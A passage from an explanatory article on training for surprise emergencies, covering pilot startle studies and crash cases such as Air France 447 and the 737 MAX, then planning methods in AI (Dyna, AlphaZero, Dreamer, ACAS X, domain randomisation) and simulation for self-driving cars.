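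The distraction probably accounts for part of the longer response time, because the pilots had to look back at the instruments to understand what was happening. It may also have added to the height they lost, which averaged about 1,500 feet in the expected stall and 1,700 in the unexpected one. It explains less convincingly why pilots skipped the trim or rolled too early. The pilots also hadn't fully mastered the recovery, since only half of them handled the warnings correctly even in the expected stall. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might hold up under surprise. Every pilot did recover safely.

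Many of the errors may come from an old habit. When an aircraft tips to one side on an ordinary flight, the pilot levels the wings. The simulated stall also made one wing drop, but the recovery procedure puts lowering the nose first. According to Landman's 2019 account, none of the 20 pilots held off levelling the wings to lower the nose first, even when they expected the stall. This goes further than the table and is hard to reconcile with it, but both suggest that the newly practised order was competing with a much older response. In Hardwick's experiment on habits, people slipped back to an old response when they had little time to prepare.

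An earlier test of stall training gave a similar result. In one scenario in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure they had been briefed on, and fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped. The study didn't compare this with a stall the pilots expected, so it can't show how many of the errors came from surprise.

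### What the crew of Air France 447 didn't recognise

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, thought that startle and "emotional shock" could explain the pilot's excessive control inputs, according to *Surprise & Startle* (2023), a guide from the training company CAE.

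The crew of flight 447 had a memorised procedure for the loss of airspeed data, which was to set a nose angle and engine power that keep an aircraft safe without any speed reading. But the BEA pointed out that a crew has to identify a failure before using the procedure for it. This crew didn't recognise the loss of airspeed data or the stall that followed.

The stall warning sounded continuously for nearly a minute. It later stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose and the readings became valid again. Lowering the nose was correct, but it seemed to set off the warning. A pilot judging by the immediate result would have concluded that it was a mistake, and only someone who understood how the system worked could have made sense of the warning.

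Other crews had also failed to recognise the loss of airspeed data. *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge* (Clewley and Nixon, 2020) reports that the BEA looked at 13 earlier cases of similar failures at five airlines. At least nine of the crews misdiagnosed the failure or didn't diagnose it at all, and none appeared to use the correct procedure. Those flights landed safely, so a crew can survive this failure without recognising it, at least if nobody drastically changes the flight path.

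Clewley and Nixon suggest that pilots learn typical examples of an emergency and have trouble with the others, much as people identify a robin as a bird more easily than a penguin. They asked 70 pilots to rate how typical three kinds of unsafe landing approach were, from 1 to 9. Flying too fast scored 5.8, descending too fast 4.9, and having the engines at idle 4.7. All three should make a crew abandon the landing. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines crew with more than 26,000 flying hours between them let their speed drop with the engines at idle and hit a sea wall at San Francisco. But the ratings differ only modestly, and the pilots were reading descriptions, so the ratings don't show that pilots would miss the less typical cases in flight.

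Training did little to prepare crews for less typical forms of an emergency. The BEA found that the Air France crew had no high-altitude training in manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It also described the usual exercises as "repetitive, well known to crews" (quoted in Landman).

### Why a known drill failed on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

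Boeing had assumed that if MCAS went wrong, the crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser, in which the small wing at the tail moves without the pilots' command. Pilots memorise a drill for this, which includes using two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the assumption in 2019. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the way MCAS would have moved the stabiliser, but not the false sensor reading. The test pilots therefore had few signs to interpret beyond the nose going down, the controls getting heavier and the trim wheel turning.

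In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. These began around take-off, before MCAS had moved the stabiliser. A crew who had started to deal with a stall or unreliable airspeed would have had to rethink the problem to recognise a runaway stabiliser. MCAS also stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it and started again a few seconds later, whereas the drill described a continuous movement. The Lion Air pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS.

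The Safety Board concluded that the crews' responses didn't match Boeing's assumptions. But a different crew, who flew the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before the crash, did find the right drill. They used the cut-out switches and landed. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, who may have had more attention to spare. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the trim wheel hard to turn by hand, and the first officer said that manual trim wasn't working. Pilots therefore have to recognize the fault early enough for the drill to work.

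Adding more alerts may not solve the problem, because alerts can fail to bring about the right response. *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents* (Mumaw, Haworth and Feary, 2019) examines 28 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of their aircraft's speed or attitude. The alerting process failed in all 28, and in 20 the crew never became aware of the hazard. Because the study covers only events that had gone wrong, these figures don't show how often alerts work, but they do mean that designers can't assume a pilot who has received an alert has understood it.

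Boeing tested whether pilots could handle the fault once its main symptom was obvious. A better test would start with the broken sensor, reproduce all its effects, and not tell the pilots what to expect.

### Practising an emergency in different forms

Landman also describes an experiment, first published in 2018, on whether unpredictable practice prepares pilots better. Twenty airline pilots flew a largely unfamiliar type of aircraft in a simulator, a light aircraft with two propellers. If one engine fails, the other turns and rolls the aircraft towards the dead engine. The pilot can counter this with the flight controls, but they become less effective at low speed, and below about 80 knots they can't counter full power from one engine. Adding power is a natural response when the aircraft is sinking, but at low speed it can then make the pilot lose control.

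Both groups flew 14 practice runs: six with engine failures at take-off, and four with rudder failures and four with engine failures during a low pass over the runway. Ten pilots flew them in a mixed order, with changes in the wind and in when and how each fault occurred. Before each new pair of runs, they heard only that something would fail, and they got an explanation after the first attempt. The other ten repeated each exercise several times in nearly identical form, and knew in advance what would fail and how to respond. Each group flew for about half an hour.

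Varied practice seemed worse at first, because pilots who trained that way usually took longer to identify the faults. The main test came later, at an unfamiliar airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power during take-off, the left one faltered briefly, and then the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had to fly a circuit and land, which they had never practised with these faults.

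| Result of the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of time after the rudder failure spent using unequal throttle to help control the aircraft | 46% | 18% |
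| Average time to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |

Two other tests checked whether the groups had already differed before the practice. In one, the airspeed indicator read too low after take-off, and the error grew by one knot every second. Pilots who had practised varied engine and rudder failures took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault, and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other test, pilots landed without a working rudder, once before the practice and once after. Both groups improved by similar amounts, so better handling of the controls doesn't explain the result.

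If the type of practice made no difference, a gap at least as large as nine against two, in either direction, would arise by chance in about one in 180 such experiments. But with only ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 27 to 87 percentage points. The assignment also wasn't fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots into the predictable group to balance experience. Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost roll control during practice and may have learned from that, but the difference remained significant without them.

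The surprise test took place in the same session as the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until an airline pilot needed the drill, which may be six months or ten years after last practising it. The training was also too short to make anyone proficient. Predictable repetition might do better if it continued until pilots had mastered the task.

### A better model, or more stored responses?

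Varied practice may have helped the pilots by improving their world model, here their understanding of how power, speed and the controls affect one another. They could then have used that understanding to work out a landing they had never tried. The throttle settings support this explanation. Both groups knew about the 80-knot limit, but the pilots with varied practice used much less power as they reached it. Three pilots with predictable practice added power after losing roll control, which made the problem worse. The varied group also rated the failures easier to understand.

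Another explanation is that these pilots had stored a broader set of responses. All the pilots had learned to use unequal throttle when the rudder failed, but those who had practiced it in different winds and at different speeds may have used it more readily at a new airport, without reasoning about why it worked. Mixing the exercises also made them choose a response each time, which may have improved how well they matched responses to situations. However, they weren't significantly faster at naming the faults in the test, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

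Both kinds of learning probably took place. The throttle results suggest that the pilots had developed a better model, but a narrow one, since practice with engines and rudders gave no clear advantage with a faulty airspeed indicator. Nothing in the results suggests that the pilots had become better at reframing in general.

The experiment did not include a version of the devaluation test, which could separate the two explanations. After the practice, the researchers could tell the pilots that the engines now sat so close to the fuselage that unequal power hardly turned the aircraft. Pilots who relied on a model would immediately stop steering with unequal throttle and worry less about adding power, while pilots who relied on stored responses would carry on as before.

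A pilot who has always known which engine will fail, and when, has learned from a narrow range of experience. Nam and colleagues' world models went wrong because they learned from similarly narrow expert recordings. Designers of artificial agents can vary simulated emergencies on a much larger scale than airlines can.

### Teaching pilots to pause

No training programme can include every emergency, so researchers have also tried teaching a general response to surprise. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, from Delft University of Technology, notes that varied practice helps with surprises related to the training, but that the best preparation for unrelated ones is still an open question. It tested a four-item checklist as a way to prepare pilots for those.

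Landman's thesis reports a trial of such a checklist. The pilot first relaxes deliberately, then calls out the basic flight readings, describes the problem and makes a plan, so the checklist is a stored response that leads to planning. Twelve pilots trained with it and twelve without it, and all then faced four surprising scenarios. The checklist group planned ahead better, but their immediate responses were worse, apparently because they tended to start the checklist too early. A pilot has to have the aircraft under control before starting the checklist.

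The best-known European trial took place at the Dutch airline KLM in 2016. *Startle Effect Management*, a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists 40 pilots in its summary and 44 in its results. The pilots learned a method called "unload, roll, power", named after the steps for recovering an aircraft from a dangerous attitude. To unload, pilots push their backs into the seat, breathe deeply, relax their muscles and ask how their colleague is. To roll, they say what they can see, hear, feel and smell before interpreting any of it. To apply power, they think ahead and question their assumptions. If they have to protect themselves or control the flight path immediately, they do that before starting the method.

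The training took about three hours, split between a classroom and a simulator. Nineteen pilots had usable scores from before and after the training. The number who called out observations before interpreting them rose from 8 to 16, the only improvement that NLR reports as statistically significant. Self-control didn't improve, but 17 of the 19 had stayed calm in the first test, which left little room for improvement. Pilots are hard to surprise in a simulator because they expect things to go wrong there.

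The trial is weak evidence that the method works. It had no untrained comparison group, and each test used a different emergency. In the first test, one pilot's main screens went blank, and in the last, a lightning strike froze a control panel. The pilots may have improved because the last test was easier or because they had warmed up. The instructors who scored them would also have known whether they had done the training. The main measure was whether pilots gathered information the way they had just learned, rather than whether they solved the problem.

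EASA's summary of the trial, *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, states that classroom and simulator training together worked significantly better than classroom training alone. All the pilots had the classroom session before the simulator coaching, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of extra practice. Some of what they learned also faded within the session, with the share of pilots who used deep breathing falling from 71% after the classroom training to 50% after the simulator coaching.

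Few pilots reported using the method when they were startled or surprised in flight. Right after the training, 28 of the 44 said they would use it in future. Two months later, 18 pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire, and about half of them had since been startled or surprised in flight. Only one had used the method to control their emotions at the time, though seven had found it calming in other circumstances. NLR suggests this was because one session wasn't enough and the pilots' colleagues usually hadn't had the training. It estimated that teaching the method to an airline's 3,000 pilots would cost about €7.4 million at the start and €0.7 million a year after that.

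Another airline's simpler method did no better. It had pilots turn their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Very few did this in the simulator scenario that followed, and the pilots had a low opinion of it. Landman suspects they had too little explanation and practice, though the method itself may also have been less useful than a checklist.

Like any other drill, a method for managing surprise depends on the pilot noticing that it is needed. A pilot who has confidently misread the situation may not feel surprised at all. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* examines pilots' views of a "reset method" in airline use since 2017, and cites earlier feedback that pilots don't use such methods in full in flight. If pilots paused during every abnormal event, including minor ones, the pause might become a habit that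 doesn't depend on feeling surprised.

### What airlines should vary

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, set out a broader change in a 2013 manual on evidence-based training, in which airlines use accident reports and flight data to decide what pilots need to practise. Instructors assess general abilities, such as managing the flight path and solving problems, as well as how pilots perform set manoeuvres. The manual also recommends varying the type of event and when it happens. Landman and colleagues supported that advice in 2017, but the evidence they cited came from sport. The Delft experiment has since tested the advice with pilots, though not as part of a full airline programme.

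Records can reveal a mismatch between what pilots practise and what happens to them. Pilots typically practise abandoning a take-off because an engine has failed. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* reviewed 175 NASA reports of business jets that abandoned a take-off at high speed, and found that engine trouble had caused only two, fewer than burst tyres, for example. The reports were voluntary, so the proportions may be off, but a pilot who has only practised the engine failure has had little practice at recognising anything else.

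The rarest failures may not appear in past records, but an airline can still vary the ordinary parts of an exercise, such as the weather, airport, timing, misleading alerts and whether anything fails. Pilots also need some predictable practice, because they can't choose a drill they have never learned. Landman recommends teaching a checklist for handling surprise in initial training and adding unpredictable exercises later.

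Researchers are still trying to separate the effects of startle from those of surprise. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) investigates how each affects the way pilots process information in simulated emergencies. The distinction matters for training because breathing exercises might calm a startled pilot without correcting a false belief about what the aircraft is doing. A useful next experiment would teach one group of pilots to pause, train a second on varied scenarios, give a third both kinds of training, and test all three without warning several months later.

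## Can planning be done in advance and its results stored?

An agent can plan for an emergency before it happens and store the result. Engineers do this when they write a checklist. A program can do it by simulating the emergency many times and recording the best action for each situation in a table or a neural network. When the emergency comes, the program only has to look up the action, so it gets much of the benefit of planning without the delay.

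### Planning now or planning ahead

In decision-time planning, an agent works out what to do in its current situation and usually discards the calculation afterwards. In background planning, it uses a model to improve stored values for many situations, not just the current one. *World Models* (2026) describes background planning as moving the computation needed for planning into training.

Like a habit's values, values from background planning can go out of date when the goal changes. A program that has stored the best diversion airport for every point on a route may give the wrong answer once a passenger has a heart attack and needs a hospital. A decision-time planner can use the same model with the new goal, though *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it is much slower.

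Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the results of the two kinds of planning when an agent has to respond quickly. In their simplest comparison, the decision-time planner makes one round of improvements to an existing policy, while the background planner works out the best policy for the whole model. The background planner's policy is always at least as good when both are evaluated in the model. This is also true in reality if the model ranks the two policies correctly, but if it ranks them the wrong way round, the decision-time planner does at least as well.

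This result depends more on how thoroughly each agent plans than on when it plans. A decision-time planner that searched every branch would choose the same actions as the background planner, and its choices would suffer just as much from a wrong model.

To test the theorem, Alver and Precup gave both planners ten models of a small grid. In the first model, the goal was in the wrong place, and in each later one it was closer to the right place. The decision-time planner did better with the first five models and the background planner with the last five.

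The study also compared planners that used neural networks in small mazes, some with lava to avoid. The decision-time planner did as well as the background planner or better. It learned its stored values only from real experience. The background planner could also learn from simulated experience, but this slowed its progress. When it learned from simulated experience alone, it sometimes never reached good performance, even though each simulation ran for only one step. When the mazes changed, the background planner's model kept producing experience that resembled the old mazes. These results suggest that practising with a poor model can be worse than not practising, though the study covered only one pair of algorithms in simple environments.

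### Practising one failure many times

Richard Sutton's Dyna, which dates from 1990, combines real experience with background planning. After each real action, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the stored value of the action from the reward and the next state.
2. It records in its model what the action led to.
3. It picks situations and actions from its past and uses the model to predict what would follow.
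4. It updates their stored values as if the predicted results had really happened.

Suppose an agent has had one engine failure. It turned towards a field, glided to it and landed, earning a reward of 100. All its values started at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and future rewards count in full. In each imagined round, the agent repeats the three steps in their original order.

| Practice so far | Value of turning towards the field | Value of gliding to it | Value of landing |
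|---|---|---|---|
| One real failure | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Plus 1 imagined round | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| Plus 2 imagined rounds | 13 | 50 | 88 |
| Plus 5 imagined rounds | 66 | 89 | 98 |
| Plus 10 imagined rounds | 97 | 99 | 100 |

Without the imagined rounds, the agent would rate turning towards the field no higher than any action it had never tried, so it would have to choose at random at the next failure. It could learn the same values from ten more real failures, but at one failure in 100,000 flights, that would take about a million flights.

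Imagined practice adds no new facts about the world. If the landing succeeded by luck, imagined practice makes the agent confident in a response that usually fails. The agent also learns nothing about actions it didn't try, unless its model can predict their results from other experience.

The order of the imagined steps also affects how many the agent needs. In the first imagined round, the agent wasted a step on turning towards the field, because the value of gliding there was still 0. Prioritised sweeping, which Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson introduced in 1993, avoids this by first updating the values that would change most. When the value of one situation changes a lot, the agent next updates the situations that lead to it. In the example, the agent would work backwards from the landing and raise the value of turning to 12.5 after two imagined steps instead of four.

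Choosing what to practise is especially important for rare events. An agent that picked at random from its memories of 100,000 flights would hardly ever practise the one with the failure. Prioritised sweeping puts a surprising crash at the front of the queue because it ranks situations by how much their values would change. That change doesn't always match the harm a wrong choice would do, so a designer may want to give extra practice to the most dangerous situations.

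### How AlphaZero stores the results of search

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program from 2017 that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, plans both in advance and during play. Its neural network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero then searches ahead from the position. At each point in the search, it follows the move with the highest score:

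score(a) = Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the search so far after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, and n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total for all moves from that point, and c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose the search has tried moves from a position 100 times, c is 1, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The network gave one move a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average result of 0.5, so its score is 0.57. The network gave another move a probability of only 0.05, but the search tried it once and got 0.7. Its score is 0.95, so the search tries it again. The network directs the search towards promising moves, but the search can still correct the network's errors.

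During training, AlphaZero plays against itself and trains a neural network to predict the moves its search favored and the winner of each game. The improved network then guides the search to better moves, which the network learns in turn. Thomas Anthony and colleagues, who developed a similar method in the same year, called it expert iteration. The search is the expert, and the network is an apprentice that learns to reach the same conclusions without searching.

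The trained network is a stored response, but search still improves on it. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that plays only Go, at 5,185 points with search and 3,055 without. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Search can help in an unusual position because it starts from the position on the board, whereas the network has to generalise from other positions. However, AlphaZero knows the rules of the game exactly, while a pilot with an unexplained engine failure has no perfect model of the situation.

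Animals also seem to plan less as they gain experience. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that hesitate and look back and forth at a maze junction, and do this less as they learn the route. Habits might also make the remaining planning more efficient. In *Habits of Mind*, Éltető and Dayan (2023) built a planner that stores action sequences it has often performed and treats each one as a single step.

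Éltető and Dayan tested a planner with habits on puzzles in which it had to fill a shape with four blocks. In some puzzles, two or three of the blocks always went together. When they cut the number of positions the planner could examine from 50 to 12, 8, 5 and finally 1, it solved more of these puzzles than a planner without habits. It had no advantage when the blocks were in unpredictable positions.

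The planner saved effort by not considering each choice within a familiar sequence, which could be dangerous in an emergency. For example, a pilot who always lowers the wheels and then the flaps before landing might plan to do the same when landing on water, where lowered wheels can make the aircraft flip over.

### Learning inside a world model

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, but in most real tasks the agent has to learn its model. Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a world model from recorded experience and then trains a policy almost entirely on experience simulated by that model. The model predicts a compressed description of each situation instead of a full image, which takes less computation.

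Dreamer spreads rewards back through an imagined sequence faster than the simple version of Dyna. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives its target for the value at step t as

V_t^λ = r_t + γ [(1 − λ) V(z_{t+1}) + λ V_{t+1}^λ]

where z_{t+1} is the next imagined situation and V is its stored value. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent relies on the rest of the imagined sequence instead of the stored value. In the engine-failure example, with λ at 0.95 and all values at 0, the targets for landing, gliding and turning are 100, 95 and about 90. One imagined sequence is therefore enough to show that turning towards the field is worthwhile.

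Researchers often test such agents in Minecraft, a game in which the player must gather materials and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of Dreamer was the first program to mine a diamond from scratch without human data. It practised in the real game as well as in its model.

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without practising in the game itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They then trained a policy to imitate the players and improved it by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The reinforcement learning helped most with the hardest steps. In 1,000 hour-long test games, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A general vision-language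 model adapted to imitate the players made the iron pickaxe in 11%.

A success rate of 0.7% is low, since experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes. But the agent had to learn sequences of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions without trying any of them in the real game. The same approach could suit emergencies that are too dangerous to practice for real, if the model is accurate.

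In another experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested what the model could learn from video alone. They gave it video from all three of the game's worlds but a record of the players' actions in only one. In the other two, the actions improved its predictions 76% to 80% as much as they would have if it had also been trained on action records from those worlds. A model trained without video of one of these worlds did poorly in it. Video of real emergencies might therefore be useful even without a record of what the operator did, as long as the controls still work as usual, unlike a throttle after the engine has stopped.

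Newer methods try to keep the model accurate as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robots inside a model that predicts video and whether the robot will succeed. As the policy improves, it reaches situations missing from the model's original data, where most of the model's errors occur. World-VLA-Loop therefore retrains the model on the new policy's behaviour. Another method, Horizon Imagination, predicts several future frames at once to make longer imagined sequences practical, though longer sequences give errors more time to build up.

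### ACAS X: a plan for every encounter

ACAS X, which helps aircraft avoid collisions, shows how background planning can work in a real emergency system. Its predecessor, TCAS, is mandatory on large airliners worldwide. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, assuming that both aircraft will continue in straight lines and that a pilot will respond five seconds after the instruction.

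Pilots don't always respond as the rules' designers assumed. In 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller, TCAS didn't reverse its instruction to the other aircraft, and the two collided.

In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe how they replaced the rules with a plan computed in advance. They started with a model that gives the probability of each possible next position and speed of the two aircraft, and allows for pilots who respond early, late or not as instructed. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerting the pilots, reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

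A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. In a made-up example, the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for each step with an alert. Without an alert, an aircraft stays in its height band 80% of the time, drifts up one band 10% of the time, and drifts down one band 10% of the time. After an instruction to climb, it rises one band 70% of the time, rises two bands 10%, and stays where it is 20%.

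| Steps before possible collision | Height compared with the other aircraft | Expected cost of no alert | Expected cost of "climb" | Stored action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same band | 800 | 210 | Climb |
| 1 | One band above | 100 | 10 | Climb |
| 1 | Two bands above | 0 | 10 | No alert |
| 2 | Same band | 170 | 59 | Climb |

The last row uses the results of the other three. With two steps left, an instruction to climb costs 10, plus 20% of 210, 70% of 10 and 10% of 0, for a total of 59. An instruction to descend would cost the same in the two rows where the aircraft are in the same band. The computer doesn't have to list whole flight paths, because the stored costs account for everything that could happen later.

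The real problem has up to 10 million states. The calculation took about ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second and looks up the best action in the table. Because its sensors are imperfect, it considers a range of possible states and how likely each is.

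The optimisation also found a strategy that TCAS didn't use. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same height and there is still time, waiting a moment can be best, because it will soon be clearer which one will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this strategy surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of a near collision to about 5% of the risk with no system, compared with about 9% for TCAS, a reported improvement of 47%. ACAS X also gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. It gave 56% fewer for aircraft intentionally passing 500 feet above or below each other, and 78% fewer for those passing 1,000 feet above or below.

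These results came after six rounds of adjustment. In each round, experts reviewed the system's performance in the simulations and changed the penalties it used or set new targets. Because the same models and data were used both to adjust the system and to test it, it might do less well in encounters it wasn't tuned for. The simulations did include replays of more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS.

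ACAS X did worse than TCAS when two aircraft approached parallel runways, giving 38% more alerts. The designers hadn't explicitly included these approaches in the model because they are rarely dangerous unless someone makes a mistake. The table therefore treated a normal approach as a possible collision.

Regulators and manufacturers have since developed ACAS X well beyond this prototype. *ACAS X*, an overview from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for airliners, helicopters, and large and small unmanned aircraft, and describes billions of hours of simulated test flights.

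### Fitting the table into a neural network

A table grows quickly as designers add variables. If a new variable has 40 possible values, a table with 10 million states becomes one with 400 million. ACAS Xu, the version for large unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, so it has to track the aircraft's horizontal positions and directions. In 2016, Kyle Julian, Kochenderfer and others trained neural networks to reproduce a table of more than two gigabytes in less than three megabytes.

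The networks only approximate the table, so they could give a dangerous answer that the table wouldn't. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked them with a program called Reluplex. It proved that several safety rules held for every input within a given range, which no number of test flights could do, and it found an input for which one network broke an expected rule. The original system is also difficult to verify, because its behaviour depends on probabilities. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou studied how far automatic methods could help.

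### Training in many slightly different simulators

A designer who isn't sure how the real world behaves can train an agent in many versions of the simulator, a method called domain randomisation. The designer might vary the wind, the weight of the aircraft, the delay in its sensors and how quickly it descends without power.

Suppose an engine stops at 3,000 feet and the aircraft glides at 70 knots. A smooth field is 4.8 nautical miles away and a rougher one is 3.8 miles away. In a simulator where the aircraft always descends at 700 feet a minute, it can glide 5 miles, so the agent learns to choose the smooth field. If the real aircraft descends at 800 feet a minute, it will land about 0.4 miles short of that field. If the simulator instead picks each descent rate uniformly at random between 600 and 900 feet a minute, the aircraft can reach the smooth field only 43% of the time but can always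 reach the rough one, so the agent learns to choose the rough one.

This makes the agent safer when the designer is uncertain, but too cautious if the aircraft does descend at 700 feet a minute. An agent with memory can do better by measuring its rate of descent in the first few seconds and choosing a field to match.

OpenAI tested domain randomisation in 2018 with a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block to a series of positions. After training with varied physics and other conditions, the real hand typically reached 13 positions in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck, compared with none after training without variation. This fits Landman's finding that varied practice helped airline pilots.

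### When the model is wrong

Planners tend to favour actions that their model overrates, and an agent that trains inside a model can store such an action as its response. For example, if a flight model wrongly predicts that a steep turn at low speed loses almost no height, the agent will probably learn to turn back to the runway every time. More practice inside the model makes this worse, because the agent has more chances to find the mistake. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) names this problem, known as model exploitation, as a limitation of Dreamer's approach.

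*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows why some errors do more harm than others. Errors in the predicted rewards that average zero tend to cancel out over many imagined runs. But if the model consistently overrates certain actions, the policy keeps moving towards them however many runs the agent completes. The flight model's mistake about steep turns is of this second kind.

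Dreamer 4 reduces exploitation by penalising the policy for straying too far from how people played. The penalty keeps the agent away from strange actions that work only in the model, but it could also stop the agent from finding a good response to an emergency that no person in the recordings had faced. Retraining the model on the agent's new behaviour, as World-VLA-Loop does, would correct the mistake about steep turns, but only after someone had tried one in a real aircraft or a more accurate simulator.

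The other main problem is that designers may leave an event out of the model. Domain randomisation doesn't solve this, because it varies only what the designer chose to vary. TCAS's designers hadn't allowed for a crew that did the opposite of what it was told, and changed the rules only later. ACAS X covers such crews because its designers knew about Überlingen.

Planning can help designers find some of these weaknesses before they cause an accident. Researchers have used a tree search to find the most likely simulated encounters in which ACAS X fails to prevent a near collision, and it was far more effective than random simulation. But the search can explore only encounters the simulator can produce.

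## Does simulated practice prepare self-driving cars for rare events?

Like an airline, a fleet of self-driving cars meets hazards that most people never will. A person who drives 780,000 miles in a lifetime has less than an 8% chance of meeting a hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026, so its cars would have met such a hazard about 27 times.

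Because the cars run largely the same software, they can also all make the same mistake until an update corrects it. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes around San Francisco. Waymo also practises in simulation far more than any airline could. US regulators publish its safety defect reports, so outsiders can compare the practice with what happened on the road.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation

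The simplest way to test new driving software is to replay a recorded drive and see what the software would have done, but the other traffic in the recording can't react. Suppose a van cut across the freeway and the Waymo car braked, but the new software swerves left instead. A car in the left lane will still follow its recorded path and drive through the space the Waymo car now occupies, so testers can't tell whether that car's driver would have braked.

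In closed-loop simulation, the software chooses an action, the simulated car moves, other road users react, and the simulator produces the camera images and other sensor readings that the car would now receive. This repeats until the scene ends, so a small early error can grow into a large one, as it can on a road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient and closed-loop simulation critical, partly because reinforcement learning depends on it.

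Replay can also make a bad policy look good. Most recorded driving is steady, so a policy can predict it well by assuming that the car will keep its current speed. If the speed stays constant in 98 of every 100 recorded seconds, this policy is right 98% of the time and wrong only when the driver brakes or accelerates. In a closed loop, where the policy controls the car, it never brakes, so it hits the car ahead when that car slows down.

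KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to train a network to interpret camera images first and add the car's speed as an input only later, when the shortcut is less useful. In a simulator called AlpaSim, the resulting policy, trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, outscored Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA had trained on 80,000 hours. The two models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training order, but it does suggest that collecting more ordinary driving data isn't the only way to improve. Nam and colleagues' world models learned a similar shortcut from expert recordings, namely that the agent always approaches the block.

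### Scenes that no car recorded

A closed-loop simulator built only from Waymo's own recordings would contain few tornadoes. To address this, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and ordinary videos don't include it.

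Engineers can control the generated scenes in three ways:

- They can change what the Waymo car does, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.
- They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users.
- They can describe a change in words, such as snow or a different time of day, or ask for an entirely new scene.

The model can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have picked up. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture.

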